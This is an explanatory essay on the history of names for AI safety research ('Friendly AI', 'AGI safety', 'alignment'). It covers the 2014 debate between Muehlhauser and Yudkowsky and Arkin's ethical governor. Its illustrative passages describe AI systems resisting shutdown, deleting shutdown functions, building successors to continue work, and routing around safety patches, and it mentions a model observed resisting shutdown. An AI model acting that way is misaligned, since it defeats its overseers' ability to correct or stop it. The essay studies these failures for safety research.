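# "Safe AI", "high-assurance AI" and other names for AI safety research

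## The research that needed a name

AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable ones, reliably do what they should. Many researchers call it AI alignment, and the small group who began it called it "Friendly AI". Much of the work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. When the research started around 2000, there was no such system to study.

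Researchers have argued about what to call this research since at least 2014. Some object to "safe AI" because it makes them picture an ordinary machine with a few dangers blocked off. They prefer "high-assurance", a term from engineering, where assurance means justified confidence that a system has a stated property. Engineers design a high-assurance system from the start so that they can give unusually strong evidence of its safety. Other researchers defend "AI safety" or "alignment", or see no need for a separate name. The dispute is partly about branding and partly about how to describe the work.

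### What the work is about

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a history of the field, retells a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone gives a superintelligent system, one far cleverer than any person, the job of making as many paperclips as possible. It could make more by turning the Earth, inhabitants included, into a factory. It would make fewer if its overseers interfered, so it has a reason to stop them. The system is working properly and carrying out its instruction, but the instruction left out nearly everything its owners cared about.

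Suppose the owners correct the instruction to "make one million paperclips, then shut down safely." The system can never be completely certain that it has counted right, because its hardware may have made an error. Each recount slightly raises the probability that the total is correct, so the system now has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

Burden and colleagues describe work in which Nate Soares, later the head of the institute where "Friendly AI" began, and his co-authors asked how much value a system should place on letting people press its shut-down button. If the value is too low, the system will resist being shut down, and if it is too high, the system has a reason to behave so that people are forced to press the button. Designers might set the value so that the system is indifferent between shutting down and carrying on, but then it has a reason to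 take large risks and to force a shut-down whenever the results are less than excellent.

These thought experiments assume a machine that single-mindedly maximises one quantity. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave like that, and that nobody knows whether a general AI would. So the examples illustrate a kind of failure but do not show how likely it is.

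The same history defines a system as *aligned* if it behaves according to the values of some particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole (researchers dispute which it should be). It defines *AI existential safety* as the prevention of risks from AI that are morally comparable to human extinction, or worse. Under these definitions, an aligned system could still endanger everyone if the person whose values it follows wants something terrible.

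### MIRI and "Friendly AI"

The name "Friendly AI" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Burden and colleagues, the institute at first meant to build a safe advanced AI itself, and only later turned to the dangers of advanced AI. They could not establish when this changed.

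On 15 June 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design document nearly as long as a book. It defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky meant every such system, including those far beyond human ability, so a method could not depend on the AI staying limited in intelligence or believing something false. Such a method might work well for a while but would then fail completely. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could hold an AI in check by force.

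The definition concerns an AI's behaviour and leaves open how designers achieve it. Yudkowsky wrote that the name did not refer to copying the human instinct for friendship into a machine. He imagined a planet whose political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller there would direct cars to whichever side causes fewer accidents, without its programmers having to tell it which side that is. He also considered a case much like the paperclips, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, converts the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. He replied that everybody who hears the story recognises the behaviour as unfriendly. People therefore already know the standard, and if someone could build an AI that fully understood it, the design might need no compromises.

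MIRI's researchers have since become much gloomier. *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's views, says they expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

The 2001 glossary gives "Friendly AI" three meanings: a field of study, an AI that its makers designed to be Friendly, and an AI that is Friendly at the moment. An AI can fit the second meaning without fitting the third, and the glossary has an entry, "failure of Friendliness", for cases where a mistake leads an otherwise Friendly AI to do something unFriendly. "AI safety" names a field of work, in which people can achieve more or less, while "safe AI" describes a kind of system and can sound like a claim that it is free of danger. "Friendly AI" had to serve for both the field and the system, and the capital letter that marked the word as technical is lost in speech.

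### Why the name had become a burden by 2014

The name "Friendly AI" was still in official use at the beginning of 2014, when a notice from MIRI (2014) listed Luke Muehlhauser as the institute's executive director and Yudkowsky as a research fellow. In March it appeared in the title of a journal article, *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014). Around the middle of the year, MIRI was offering mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers money to organise their own "Friendly AI workshops".

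On 15 June 2014, thirteen years after the launch of Yudkowsky's document, MIRI's director proposed looking for another term. In *Some alternatives to “Friendly AI”*, a short post on his blog and on the discussion site LessWrong, Muehlhauser (2014) granted that "Friendly AI" was the most established term for what MIRI studied. But he thought it sounded whimsical for a serious research programme and might suggest that the institute was trying to build C-3PO, the talkative robot from *Star Wars*.

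Readers also complained about the name "Friendly AI". One thought it had come to suggest a companion robot, which hardly existed when Yudkowsky chose the name. Another had found that people took it to mean an AI that obeys orders or an AI that is your friend. Yudkowsky had disclaimed the second reading in 2001. A commenter named Toby, who talked with parts of the British government about the risks of AGI, called the name an albatross and wrote that he could never use it with officials without undermining his case.

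Muehlhauser was more worried about recruitment. He argued in the comments that MIRI needed brilliant researchers and that a "whimsical home-brewed term" put them off. He admitted that other things put them off too, including a tone that academics found shockingly arrogant and an apparent ignorance of related work, so it is hard to say how much of the trouble came from the name. Toby's report is better evidence because he describes what he could and could not say in actual meetings, though it is still one man's judgement.

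"Friendly AI" had some defenders. One reader thought the name could spread very easily and would have kept it for explaining MIRI's work to a five-year-old. Yudkowsky also defended it, writing that it was more or less meant not to sound like anything. He thought a more technical replacement, if MIRI wanted one, should perhaps not sound like anything either, and that Greek or Latin roots might work. One reader suggested "Certus-AI", from a Latin word for dependable, and another noted that it resembled "certifiable".

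### The candidates, and what people wanted from them

The post discussed "AGI safety", "high-assurance AGI", "AGI control", "ethical AGI" and "beneficial AGI". Muehlhauser objected to "ethical AGI" for three reasons. It sounded too philosophical, and many people regard philosophy as confused and unproductive. It also seemed to presuppose moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, which many intelligent people reject. Finally, it suggested that most of the work was choosing the AI's goals, and he disagreed. A commenter had a related worry about "machine ethics", a name already in use, because it seemed to split the subject into separate normative and technical parts.

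Muehlhauser considered "Beneficial AGI" only somewhat better. Like "Friendly AI", it didn't bring mathematics and engineering to mind. He thought an outsider might imagine an isolated group of cranks writing at length, without equations, about how an AGI needs to be nice, trustworthy and even virtuous.

His complaints and those of his readers imply that a name should first of all be accurate, so that a stranger who hears it pictures roughly the right work. Someone proposed "secure AI", which would borrow the good reputation of computer security and perhaps attract money from rich organisations. Others replied that people would take it to mean protection against hackers. One of them observed that a secure facility keeps outsiders out but may well have nuclear bombs inside. In the same comments, Yudkowsky objected to "safe AI" largely because it gave a false picture of the research.

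People also wanted a name they could use in front of a professor or a minister without embarrassment, but the right name depended on the audience. One reader would have dropped "AGI" for the general public, who do not know the term, but admitted that its technical sound might help to recruit mathematicians. Another was content to use several names, with "safe AI" for lay people and "superintelligence control" for academics.

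Several readers also worried that "safe" promised too much and preferred "safer". One of them knew of no risk-free approach in any practical field. The same reader wanted the name to convey that someone had shown the AI was benevolent and would stay so. But the name also had to be easy to say, and the reader conceded that a phrase with all of that in it would not be "snappy or memorable".

A candidate can do well on one of these counts because it does badly on another, as "AGI control" does. Muehlhauser adapted the name from "the control problem", the term used in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. "AGI control" is short and sober. He also thought it more believable than "safe AGI" or "high-assurance AGI", because it makes people think of containment, which most people find easier to imagine than an AGI that is unconfined but still safe. He thought containment was probably not an ultimate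 solution, but was content for people to find that out later. In a 2001 document, Yudkowsky had gone further and told designers to assume that forcible constraint would not work at all. So the name is more believable because it suggests an easier project than the one MIRI had in mind. A commenter made a similar point, that "control" implies restraining a process that would otherwise be hostile, whereas the aim of Friendly AI was a system that did not need restraining.

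Muehlhauser also had a moral objection to "AGI control". Some listeners would ask what gave anyone the right to confine a sentient robot, and would accuse MIRI of repeating the mistakes of the slavemasters. He thought the charge was false, since he could favour methods of control while believing that conscious machines obviously had moral value. But he needed some time to explain how the two views fit together, and a name is supposed to save its users that time.

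Nearly all of this was guesswork about how other people would react. The commenters ran a poll, and the leading name was one that at least one critic of "Friendly AI" already used. But the voters were LessWrong readers who had just read arguments about how outsiders might respond, and one of them complained that a single-choice ballot was a poor way to choose among so many options. Muehlhauser said that LessWrong readers were not the audience for the uses he had in mind.

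He ended the post by tentatively naming "AGI safety" as the term he disliked least. MIRI's own usage shifted over the following year. Muehlhauser's September 2014 newsletter announced an analysis titled "Groundwork for AGI safety engineering". In December the institute published a research agenda, excerpted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, which argued that even reliable and error-tolerant AI agents are beneficial only if they are "aligned with human interests". In MIRI's June 2015 newsletter, its director confirmed that he was leaving for a research post at the charity evaluator GiveWell. His successor, Soares, wrote in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* that MIRI studied "technical problems of long-term AI safety".

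### The main names, 2001 to 2026

Each date marks a year in which people were using the name, which is not always the year of its first use.

- **2001:** "Friendly AI", in Yudkowsky's design document.
- **2009:** "safely scalable AI", "humane AI", "benevolent AI" and "moral AI", on a Singularity Institute mailing list.
- **2014:** "the control problem", in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- **June 2014:** "AGI safety" and "high-assurance AGI", in Muehlhauser's survey of alternatives.
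- **December 2014:** "aligned with human interests", in MIRI's research agenda.
- **2015:** "long-term AI safety", in Soares's description of MIRI's work.
- **2023:** "AI existential safety", in the history by Burden and colleagues.
- **2023:** "AI control", at Redwood Research, for methods meant to hold even if an AI system works against its users.
- **2024:** "guaranteed safe AI", among researchers who want quantitative guarantees of safety.
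- **2025:** "AI security", in the new name of Britain's former AI Safety Institute.
- **2026:** "AI safety" and "alignment", both in everyday use.

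## The case against "safe AI"

In a long comment under Muehlhauser's 2014 post, Yudkowsky gave three reasons for disliking "safe AI". He thought the phrase misdescribed the work, sounded like the language of people hostile to technology, and promised a perfection that nobody could deliver. (The exchange itself points to him as the writer, since Muehlhauser's reply says he does not fault the commenter for picking "Friendly AI", and *Some alternatives to “Friendly AI”* credits Yudkowsky with that name.)

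### What Yudkowsky objected to

Yudkowsky expected people who heard "safe AI" to picture machines that are dangerous for some mysterious reason, and researchers who make them harmless with the First Law of Robotics, Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. People would imagine that researchers could patch a small set of threats, or install a "conscience module", and have the same AI as before, only safe. He compared this to imagining "a safe paperclip maximizer that doesn't harm humans".

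He believed instead that the great majority of possible self-improving AIs would be indifferent to people and would have other uses for the atoms in their bodies. He therefore thought designers had to build a system from the ground up around a utility function (the scale on which an AI ranks outcomes) that came very close to an idealised version of what people want. In an October 2013 discussion, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he already doubted that anyone could take an arbitrary AI engine and make it Friendly afterwards.

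To explain his complaint about hostility to technology, he first asked readers to imagine somebody campaigning for "safe nuclear power plants, instead of the nuclear plants we have now". If a power company did this, opponents of nuclear energy would answer that no clever valve makes a plant really safe. If outsiders did it, supporters of nuclear energy would take this as an insult to existing plants, which they consider good on the whole, and would expect the campaigners never to be satisfied.

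Yudkowsky thought MIRI was in the position of the outsiders. Most of its supporters liked technology and had watched the campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops. In their experience, "safety" meant spending unlimited money on tiny risks. Many people already believed that MIRI thought even the smallest chance of AI being dangerous justified expensive measures, an argument Yudkowsky said he had rejected at every opportunity.

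Finally, he thought "safe" was an overstatement. He wrote that even supporters of nuclear power know the plants are not perfectly safe, though they cannot say so. He could not imagine the security expert Bruce Schneier backing anything called "safe computing", and he thought talk of the "best possible" guarantee was even worse.

He would not have settled for modest safety, either. When Muehlhauser described MIRI's aim as the strongest guarantees possible, a commenter who referred to the institute as "we" corrected him, saying that it wanted adequate guarantees, which were much harder to get. Muehlhauser did not understand how they could be harder. To see how, suppose an AI rewrites its own code a billion times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals. Even if that were the best rate anyone could achieve, the expected number of corruptions would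 be a thousand, and the chance of avoiding them all would be practically zero. To keep the total risk near one per cent, the designers would need a rate of one in a hundred billion.

### Why a strong optimiser gets round patches

Yudkowsky's objection to patches rests on an argument about optimisers, systems that search through possible plans for the one that scores highest. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a site that explains AI alignment, says that when programmers penalise a plan, the system may switch to its next-best plan. That plan is often very similar and just escapes the penalty, because whatever made the original score well usually makes the similar one score well too.

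The article tells a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When its programmers give it more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin. They penalise heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise the known drugs, so it considers inventing a new one. After they rule out forcing drugs on people by any route, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. They penalise that too, and the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. Later it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce huge quantities of their own opiates.

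In an invented example, a charity gives an AI system the single goal of raising donations. The system can choose among 10,000 plans, of which 990 are harmful, such as inventing a famine or blackmailing donors. All 990 would raise more money than the best harmless plan. The programmers find 50 of the harmful plans and ban them, so the system carries out whichever of the other 940 raises the most money. It would choose a harmless plan only if the programmers banned all 990. Banning a plan may even lead the system to choose a more harmful one, because it ranks plans only by how much money they raise.

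If a system picked plans at random, each ban would help a little, and the 50 bans together would lower its chance of doing harm from 9.9 per cent to about 9.4 per cent. A perfect optimiser, however, would still do harm until the bans covered every harmful plan that outranks the best harmless one.

The programmers may also wrongly believe they have succeeded. Suppose the first version of the system can find only 60 plans, the 50 harmful ones that they banned and ten harmless ones. After the bans, it behaves perfectly and passes every test. A more capable version then finds all 10,000 plans, including the 940 harmful ones that they didn't ban. This is why Arbital's story has a happy period just before the end, and why the article warns about companies that only need today's system to show no visible problems.

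*Patch resistant*, a companion article, gives two reasons to expect so many harmful plans. One is that some harmful steps help with almost any goal. An AI can usually achieve more if nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to delete its shutdown function. If its programmers penalise that, it can write a function that restarts it after each shutdown. If they penalise running after a shutdown, it can build another system to continue its work while it is off.

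The other reason is that human values are much more complicated than the goals people can write down, so people would hate the outcomes that best satisfy those goals. An AI that tries to maximise smiling, for example, might propose pinning people's lips into a smile with metal pins. If its programmers redefine the goal in terms of the brain states that usually produce smiles, it proposes heroin. If they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes a genetic modification with the same effect.

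The article calls a problem "patch-resistant" if simple fixes are likely to fail, even though a real solution may exist. In its example from the history of AI, researchers tried to write logical rules for cases such as a burglar alarm that earthquakes can also set off, and they needed more and more special rules for the exceptions. Later researchers represented causes and their probabilities directly in a compact model, which handled the exceptions without special rules. Yudkowsky hoped alignment had a similar solution, a small set of ideas that would make a powerful AI safe without endless patching.

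Some restrictions also avoid the problem. Arbital's article recommends giving an AI a list of permitted kinds of plan instead of a list of forbidden ones. If the charity's programmers checked ten plans and allowed only those, the system would have no harmful plan to choose. But they would give up thousands of harmless plans they had not checked, some of which might have raised more money. So the argument is much stronger against lists of prohibitions than against limits in general.

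### Arkin's ethical governor

Engineers had already built a "conscience module" for military robots. Ronald Arkin, who ran the Mobile Robot Lab at the Georgia Institute of Technology, presented the prototype with Ulam and Duncan in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). The governor was meant to keep a robot's use of lethal force within the Laws of War and the Rules of Engagement, the orders that set out when soldiers may fire.

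Take an invented case in which the robot considers firing at a vehicle beside a hospital. In outline, the check that Arkin and colleagues designed would go like this:

1. People supply a set of constraints in advance. Each has a logical form that the software can test. The designers could use deontic logic, which deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.
2. The robot's planning system proposes to fire at the vehicle.
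3. The governor compares the proposal with the constraints. It finds one against firing near hospitals and blocks the shot.
4. The governor notifies the planning system, which can then change the robot's tactics or replan the whole mission.
5. The governor also warns the human operator that the action might have broken a constraint.

Arkin described the steps in his earlier 117-page report as "very preliminary and subject to major revision", in conclusions quoted in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). The report's abstract, reproduced in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots*, recommends both suppressing unethical behaviour after the robot has generated it and designing behaviour with ethical constraints from the onset. Arkin also wanted the approach to be general, and told Robohub in an interview that his group had developed an "intervening"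 version of the governor for health care.

How well Arkin's governor works depends on the planner behind it. When the governor blocks an action, it requests another from the planner, which is the same loop as in Arbital's story. For a robot with a few weapons and manoeuvres, people may be able to write rules for every case that matters, and replanning is then useful. A very capable planner with a badly chosen goal would use the loop to find harmful actions that the rules don't cover. The argument about optimisers is therefore a reason not to expect the same design to contain a superintelligent system, though it doesn't show that the governor would fail at the job it was designed for.

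Arkin's work also suggests that Yudkowsky was right to worry that people would misunderstand "safe AI". Someone who heard the term in 2014 might have pictured a moral check on an otherwise ordinary machine, which was a subject of real research but not of MIRI's.

### Yampolskiy's alternative to machine ethics

Arkin's governor belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act ethically. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013) that machines should not make ethical decisions at all. He proposed a science of "safety engineering" instead, and challenged researchers to develop systems that could prove they were safe even under recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable.

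He explained the difference in an interview with MIRI. He saw machine ethics as an attempt to build an artificial ethicist that passes moral judgement on humanity, and he was especially concerned that its judgements might include who lives and who dies. He wanted machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding" and did not debate right and wrong.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because a law-abiding machine needs some way to tell what the law forbids, and Arkin's governor was meant to make robots obey the laws of war. Yampolskiy's objection is stronger against a machine that forms its own moral opinions than against one that applies rules people have given it.

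A second paper, Yampolskiy and Fox's *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, also rejected proposals to limit the harm AIs do by constraining their behaviour. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted safety engineering "based on maximizing for what humans value". This is close to Yudkowsky's position, and the paper lists Joshua Fox as a research associate of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. But they still named the work "safety engineering", so the word "safety" had not made them think of patches.

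In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) used "machine ethics" for the problem of what a self-improving AI should value. They recommended theories that define value by people's ideal preferences, roughly what they would want if they were better informed and had thought it through. Researchers could evidently use either name for work on the design of the whole system, not just a module.

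### Whether "AI safety" has the same faults

Muehlhauser pointed out in reply that the charge of promising perfection applies mainly to the adjective "safe", because "AI safety" allows for degrees. Even the adjective is acceptable when it refers to a definite kind of error. One commenter mentioned "type safety", a property of programming languages that stops programs from treating one kind of data as another. Programmers don't take it to mean that a program can do no harm. A listener may assume that "safe AI" covers all harms, because the term doesn't specify which ones.

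Yudkowsky worried about people who distrust the language of safety, and wrote that "safety" was a word their enemies used. His worry applies to any safety vocabulary, but he named nobody who had reacted to "safe AI" with distrust. Muehlhauser had never heard AI researchers respond defensively to "AGI safety" and thought Yudkowsky was worrying about the wrong audience.

There is some later evidence of hostility, though it is weak. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an AI researcher's essay on the two terms, says accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, lump safety researchers together with AI ethicists and hate both. If so, they object to the people, and renaming the work might not help much. *Branding*, a post that argues for "AGI safety" over "AI alignment", relays a friend's report from Washington that military leaders dislike the word "safety". The explanation offered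 is that they are interested in weapons. That explanation has little to do with nuclear power or modified crops, and the report is secondhand.

The noun "safety" can also suggest patching. One reader of the 2014 post thought that "safety research" meant preventing bad outcomes while a system pursues its goal, and did not include giving it the right goal. To this reader, "AGI safety" sounded like stopping a possibly unfriendly AGI from becoming powerful enough to be dangerous. Yampolskiy and Fox evidently understood the word differently. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, which MIRI published in August 2014, evidently uses it differently too, since it switches from "high-assurance AGI" to "AGI safety" in successive sentences about starting such work early. The noun can mislead a newcomer, but it does not necessarily imply patching.

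### How much depends on the optimiser

Yudkowsky's comment is better supported as a description of the work than as a prediction about how people hear a word, but the description holds only under the conditions listed in Arbital's article. The system must search for plans in a way that lets it find another means to the same end when people block one. The setting must also be too complicated for people to list all the relevant alternatives. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that programmers can forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square does the same job. Finally, people must be unable to define exactly what they want. Chess is complicated, but its programmers can define winning exactly, so they don't need an endless list of bad positions.

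None of this requires superhuman ability. The article gives the example of a hypothetical early chess program that plays poorly and keeps moving its queen to the right-hand edge of the board. If its programmers forbid the move, it may move the queen to the left-hand edge for the same strange reason. People do something similar when a profitable practice becomes illegal and they switch to the nearest legal one. Greater ability makes the problem worse because the system can find more plans and may eventually resist correction. But a patch may work if the system does not pursue a badly defined goal by searching for the best plan.

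A commenter called Paul agreed with most of the article but doubted that anyone would build the kind of system it warns about. A design that maximises one thing and rules out some bad methods with ad hoc penalties looked "totally doomed" to him, and he expected reasonable people to explore better ones. His opponent suggested that they really disagreed about whether advanced systems would take the maximum of anything over a large space of plans. Paul had in mind "approval agents", which choose actions they expect an overseer to approve of. His opponent expected these to turn out to be maximisers too, once somebody worked out the details.

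Experiments on existing models have not settled this. *Why corrigibility is hard and important* presents MIRI's case that making an AI accept correction or shutdown is difficult. A critic's reply quotes an experimenter who saw a model resist shutdown. When the experimenter told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing its task, the resistance fell to zero. The critic took this as evidence against MIRI, whose writers had expected AIs to seek self-preservation by now. But in Arbital's story, patches also work until the system becomes more capable, so a successful patch on one model is consistent with both views.

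Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, whose company Mechanize builds tools for automating work with AI, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares lack evidence for their predictions. The argument about patches is open to the same complaint because it fits every result so far, but researchers can test one of its predictions before any catastrophe. If it applies to the systems that companies are building, fixes that held for one model should start to fail in later models that search harder and know more ways to reach the same result.

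## The case for "AI safety"

Muehlhauser replied to Yudkowsky in the comments under *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* that, after more thought, he still had no better term than "AGI safety". He would say "AI safety" to people who didn't know what "AGI" meant, when he didn't need to be as specific.

### The noun and the adjective

Yudkowsky had written that he could not imagine Bruce Schneier backing "safe computing". Muehlhauser replied that Schneier happily works in a field called "computer security". No computer is perfectly secure, so people who work on computer security promise only some degree of it, while the term "secure computing" seems to imply that the job is done. Muehlhauser had never seen scientists or technology enthusiasts object to "computer security", and many of the enthusiasts work in it. He wrote that they also want their self-driving cars to be reasonably safe, like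 everyone else.

Engineers who write safety standards make nearly the same distinction. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards organisations, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product can still carry some risk. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on their society's current values. The guide warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and it therefore advises against using "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" over "safe floor-covering". Applying this advice to "safe AI" would mean replacing it with a phrase that describes what the system is meant to do, such as "AI that accepts shutdown".

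The guide gives no figures on what the public believes, and it covers products far simpler than an AGI. But its drafters had evidently encountered the misunderstanding that worried Yudkowsky, and they still kept the noun "safety".

Their definition is also close to what MIRI wanted. The commenter who spoke for the institute as "we" had asked for adequate guarantees, which is much the same as asking for a risk to be reduced to a tolerable level. This definition doesn't make the problem easy, since the tolerable probability of a harm as severe as human extinction is presumably tiny.

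The noun "safety" can also cover work done outside the AI system. In 2022 a reader replied to *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022), a post by Soares under his forum name, that safety has several layers, including monitoring, robustness, alignment and deployment, and called it "an ongoing process that prevents bad outcomes". "Safe AI" leaves most of this out because it describes only the system.

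The comparison with computer security counters the objection that "safety" promises perfection. It helps much less against the objection that "safety" suggests patches, because many people associate computer security with software companies fixing one hole after another. Muehlhauser needed a separate answer to that second objection.

### The expository ladder

He agreed that the suggestion of patches was more of a concern, but thought it a small one. He wrote that "AGI safety" could serve as a rung in "Wittgenstein's ladder". Ludwig Wittgenstein ended his *Tractatus* by comparing its sentences to a ladder that readers should throw away once they have climbed it. Similarly, an inaccurate name can be useful if it keeps people listening long enough for someone to correct it.

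The name "AGI safety" sounds sensible enough that a computer scientist who hears it may ask what the work involves. If she pictures a list of dangers to block, the speaker can correct this harmlessly by comparing AGI to other autonomous systems on which lives depend. Engineers often build those systems from the ground up for safety because there is no short list of dangers. Almost any design they might think of will do something unintended in some state or environment. The same is true of an AGI, so researchers must design the whole system to behave well.

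Muehlhauser had interviewed two computer scientists, Michael Fisher and Benjamin Pierce, about such systems, and he thought even most computer scientists would know nothing about this way of working. A two-word name is therefore unlikely to convey it. It will need explaining whatever the field is called, so the name may as well be one that people are willing to hear explained. He thought "Friendly AI" was a non-starter for many smart or influential people, who would stop listening before they heard the explanation.

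MIRI soon published *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, which follows this order. It begins with the safety of AI systems in general, arguing that an AI acting autonomously in arbitrary domains looks particularly difficult to verify, and that the work will get much harder if AI methods become more opaque as they improve. Only after this, it gives reasons to doubt that the safety problems of AGI are just an extension of those of narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task). A reader who stopped halfway could reasonably conclude that AGI just needs more of the usual safety engineering.

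One reader was unconvinced and told Muehlhauser that "high assurance AI" captured everything he had just described better than "AI safety" did. The reply is fair, since a more accurate name would leave less to correct. Muehlhauser had already explained in his post that he didn't start with that term because AI researchers would find "high-assurance AGI" even harder to believe in than "safe AGI".

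### Whose reaction matters

Yudkowsky had worried about how listeners who like technology would react. Muehlhauser replied that appealing to them was not MIRI's bottleneck and probably would not become one. He thought that if MIRI could attract the brilliant researchers it lacked, it would not be so hard to raise money from people who like technology and from others.

Yudkowsky also cared about attracting the right people. In the October 2013 discussion that Open Philanthropy published, someone suggested that MIRI had two goals, doing useful work and attracting the right community, and he more or less agreed. He doubted that anyone could make an AI Friendly after building it, so he thought its builders would need to work from the start with a level of concern "way, way beyond" anything he saw at the time.

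This complicates Muehlhauser's argument. A name that AI researchers find comfortable may attract many people with only ordinary concern, and in Yudkowsky's view they would not be enough. But nobody starts out with the level of concern he wanted, and a researcher who dismisses the subject because of its name will not develop that concern later. The disagreement is partly about whether MIRI should look for people who already share its worries or persuade people who don't.

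Muehlhauser also wanted to reach policy-makers, and said Yudkowsky was less interested in them. Muehlhauser could cite Toby's trouble with saying "Friendly AI" to British officials. Toby added that, as far as he recalled, nobody had chosen the name with policy-makers or academics in mind, so it would be no surprise if a better one turned up. He thought it was not too late for MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to promote another. This Toby may have been the philosopher Toby Ord. According to FHI, Ord and Nick Beckstead wrote the chapter on existential risk in the UK Chief Scientific Adviser's 2014 report, which covers AI alongside biotechnology and geoengineering.

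Another commenter was thinking of the average person, who hears about many dangers and has learned from experience how seriously to take them. Such a person thinks AI powerful enough to do harm is very unlikely, and so considers the warning much less pressing than global warming. If that is right, "safety" has a drawback that neither Muehlhauser nor Yudkowsky discussed, which is that people may understand the word and still give the subject low priority.

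### Insult and impossibility

Muehlhauser raised two objections to his own favourite term. One came from a friend, who worried that AI researchers would take offence and ask whether he thought everybody else was working on *unsafe* AI. Muehlhauser had never heard this response, and he pointed out that researchers regularly talked about "software system safety", "agent safety" and "safe reinforcement learning" (reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results). People doing ordinary AI research did not seem to mind these terms.

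That is reasonable evidence that the word itself doesn't offend people, even as an adjective. But his examples come from researchers discussing technical problems in their own field. People might react differently if the same word came from an outside institute that thinks their work could end in catastrophe, and those who were offended might not have told him.

Muehlhauser was more worried that people would think the project impossible. He imagined a critic saying that MIRI wants a system that is smarter than humans, can operate in arbitrary real-world environments, invents new technologies to achieve its goals and is nevertheless safe, and that this is a pipe dream. Muehlhauser answered that many things once looked impossible and became feasible after people worked hard on them for a long time. He added that the whole world was not going to promise never to build AGI just because it was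 hard to make safe, so MIRI would work seriously on the problem for a few decades. He admitted that this was "probably not all that reassuring".

Some readers welcomed the critic's reaction. One thought half the argument was already made, and the critic only had to be persuaded that everyone was doomed without safe AI. If the critic meant "impossible" literally, this reader would explain that MIRI's definition of safety was a little looser than the critic's, but not loose enough to make the problem easy. Another would ask whether people should build an unsafe AI and hope for the best, or stop everyone else in the world from building one, which seemed just as impossible.

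These answers may persuade someone that the problem matters. They are less effective for recruiting researchers, which was Muehlhauser's main purpose, because a talented mathematician can agree that a problem is important and still choose one she expects to solve. But this difficulty comes more from the project than from the name, since any name that honestly describes a safe superhuman machine will meet the same disbelief.

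One reader also complained that "safe" usually means changing the status quo as little as possible, so the safest AGI would only automate work that people already do. This reader feared that governments and the well-off would want that, and hoped instead for an AGI that could achieve human goals far better than humans can. The engineering definition is less conservative, since ISO/IEC count suitability for purpose and cost among the things that determine a tolerable risk. But "safety" still refers only to avoiding harm, so someone who wants the name to include the benefits has a reason to prefer another.

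### Byrnes's three reasons

By the time Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, wrote the short post *Branding*, the main rival term was "AI alignment". He gave three reasons for preferring "AGI safety" in the post, which also appears in *Steve Byrnes’s Shortform*.

His first argument is close to Muehlhauser's ladder. He wrote that engineers, politicians, bureaucrats and military leaders perk up and nod when they hear "safety", because people across society appreciate the engineering that makes systems robustly do what their owners want. The same leaders and engineers, he wrote, don't know what "AI alignment" means when they first hear it.

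He also wanted a name that covers everything people in the field do. Some of them study "boxing", which means confining an AI so that it can do little to the outside world. Others study AI that is limited to one task, has little impact or doesn't pursue goals at all, and still others work on strategy and forecasting. None of this is exactly alignment, so he would call the whole field "AGI safety" and keep "alignment" for giving an AI the right values.

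Finally, he doubted that "value alignment" was the right term even for that, because it suggests that the AI should have the same values as people. People value love, for example, but an AGI should help them fall in love, not fall in love itself. He thought many proposals were really about what programmers call indirection, in which a program stores the location of a value instead of the value itself. The AI's goal would point to human brains and behaviour, and what the AI should pursue would depend on what it found there.

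The second reason seems the strongest because it depends on what researchers work on, not on how strangers react. *Don't Call It AI Alignment* similarly recommends calling the field "AI safety", and either calling the technical problem "AI control" or giving up the idea that there is one problem to solve. However, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* complains that "AI safety" has become too broad, and now means general ethical and security concerns. Byrnes partly avoids this problem by writing "AGI" instead of "AI".

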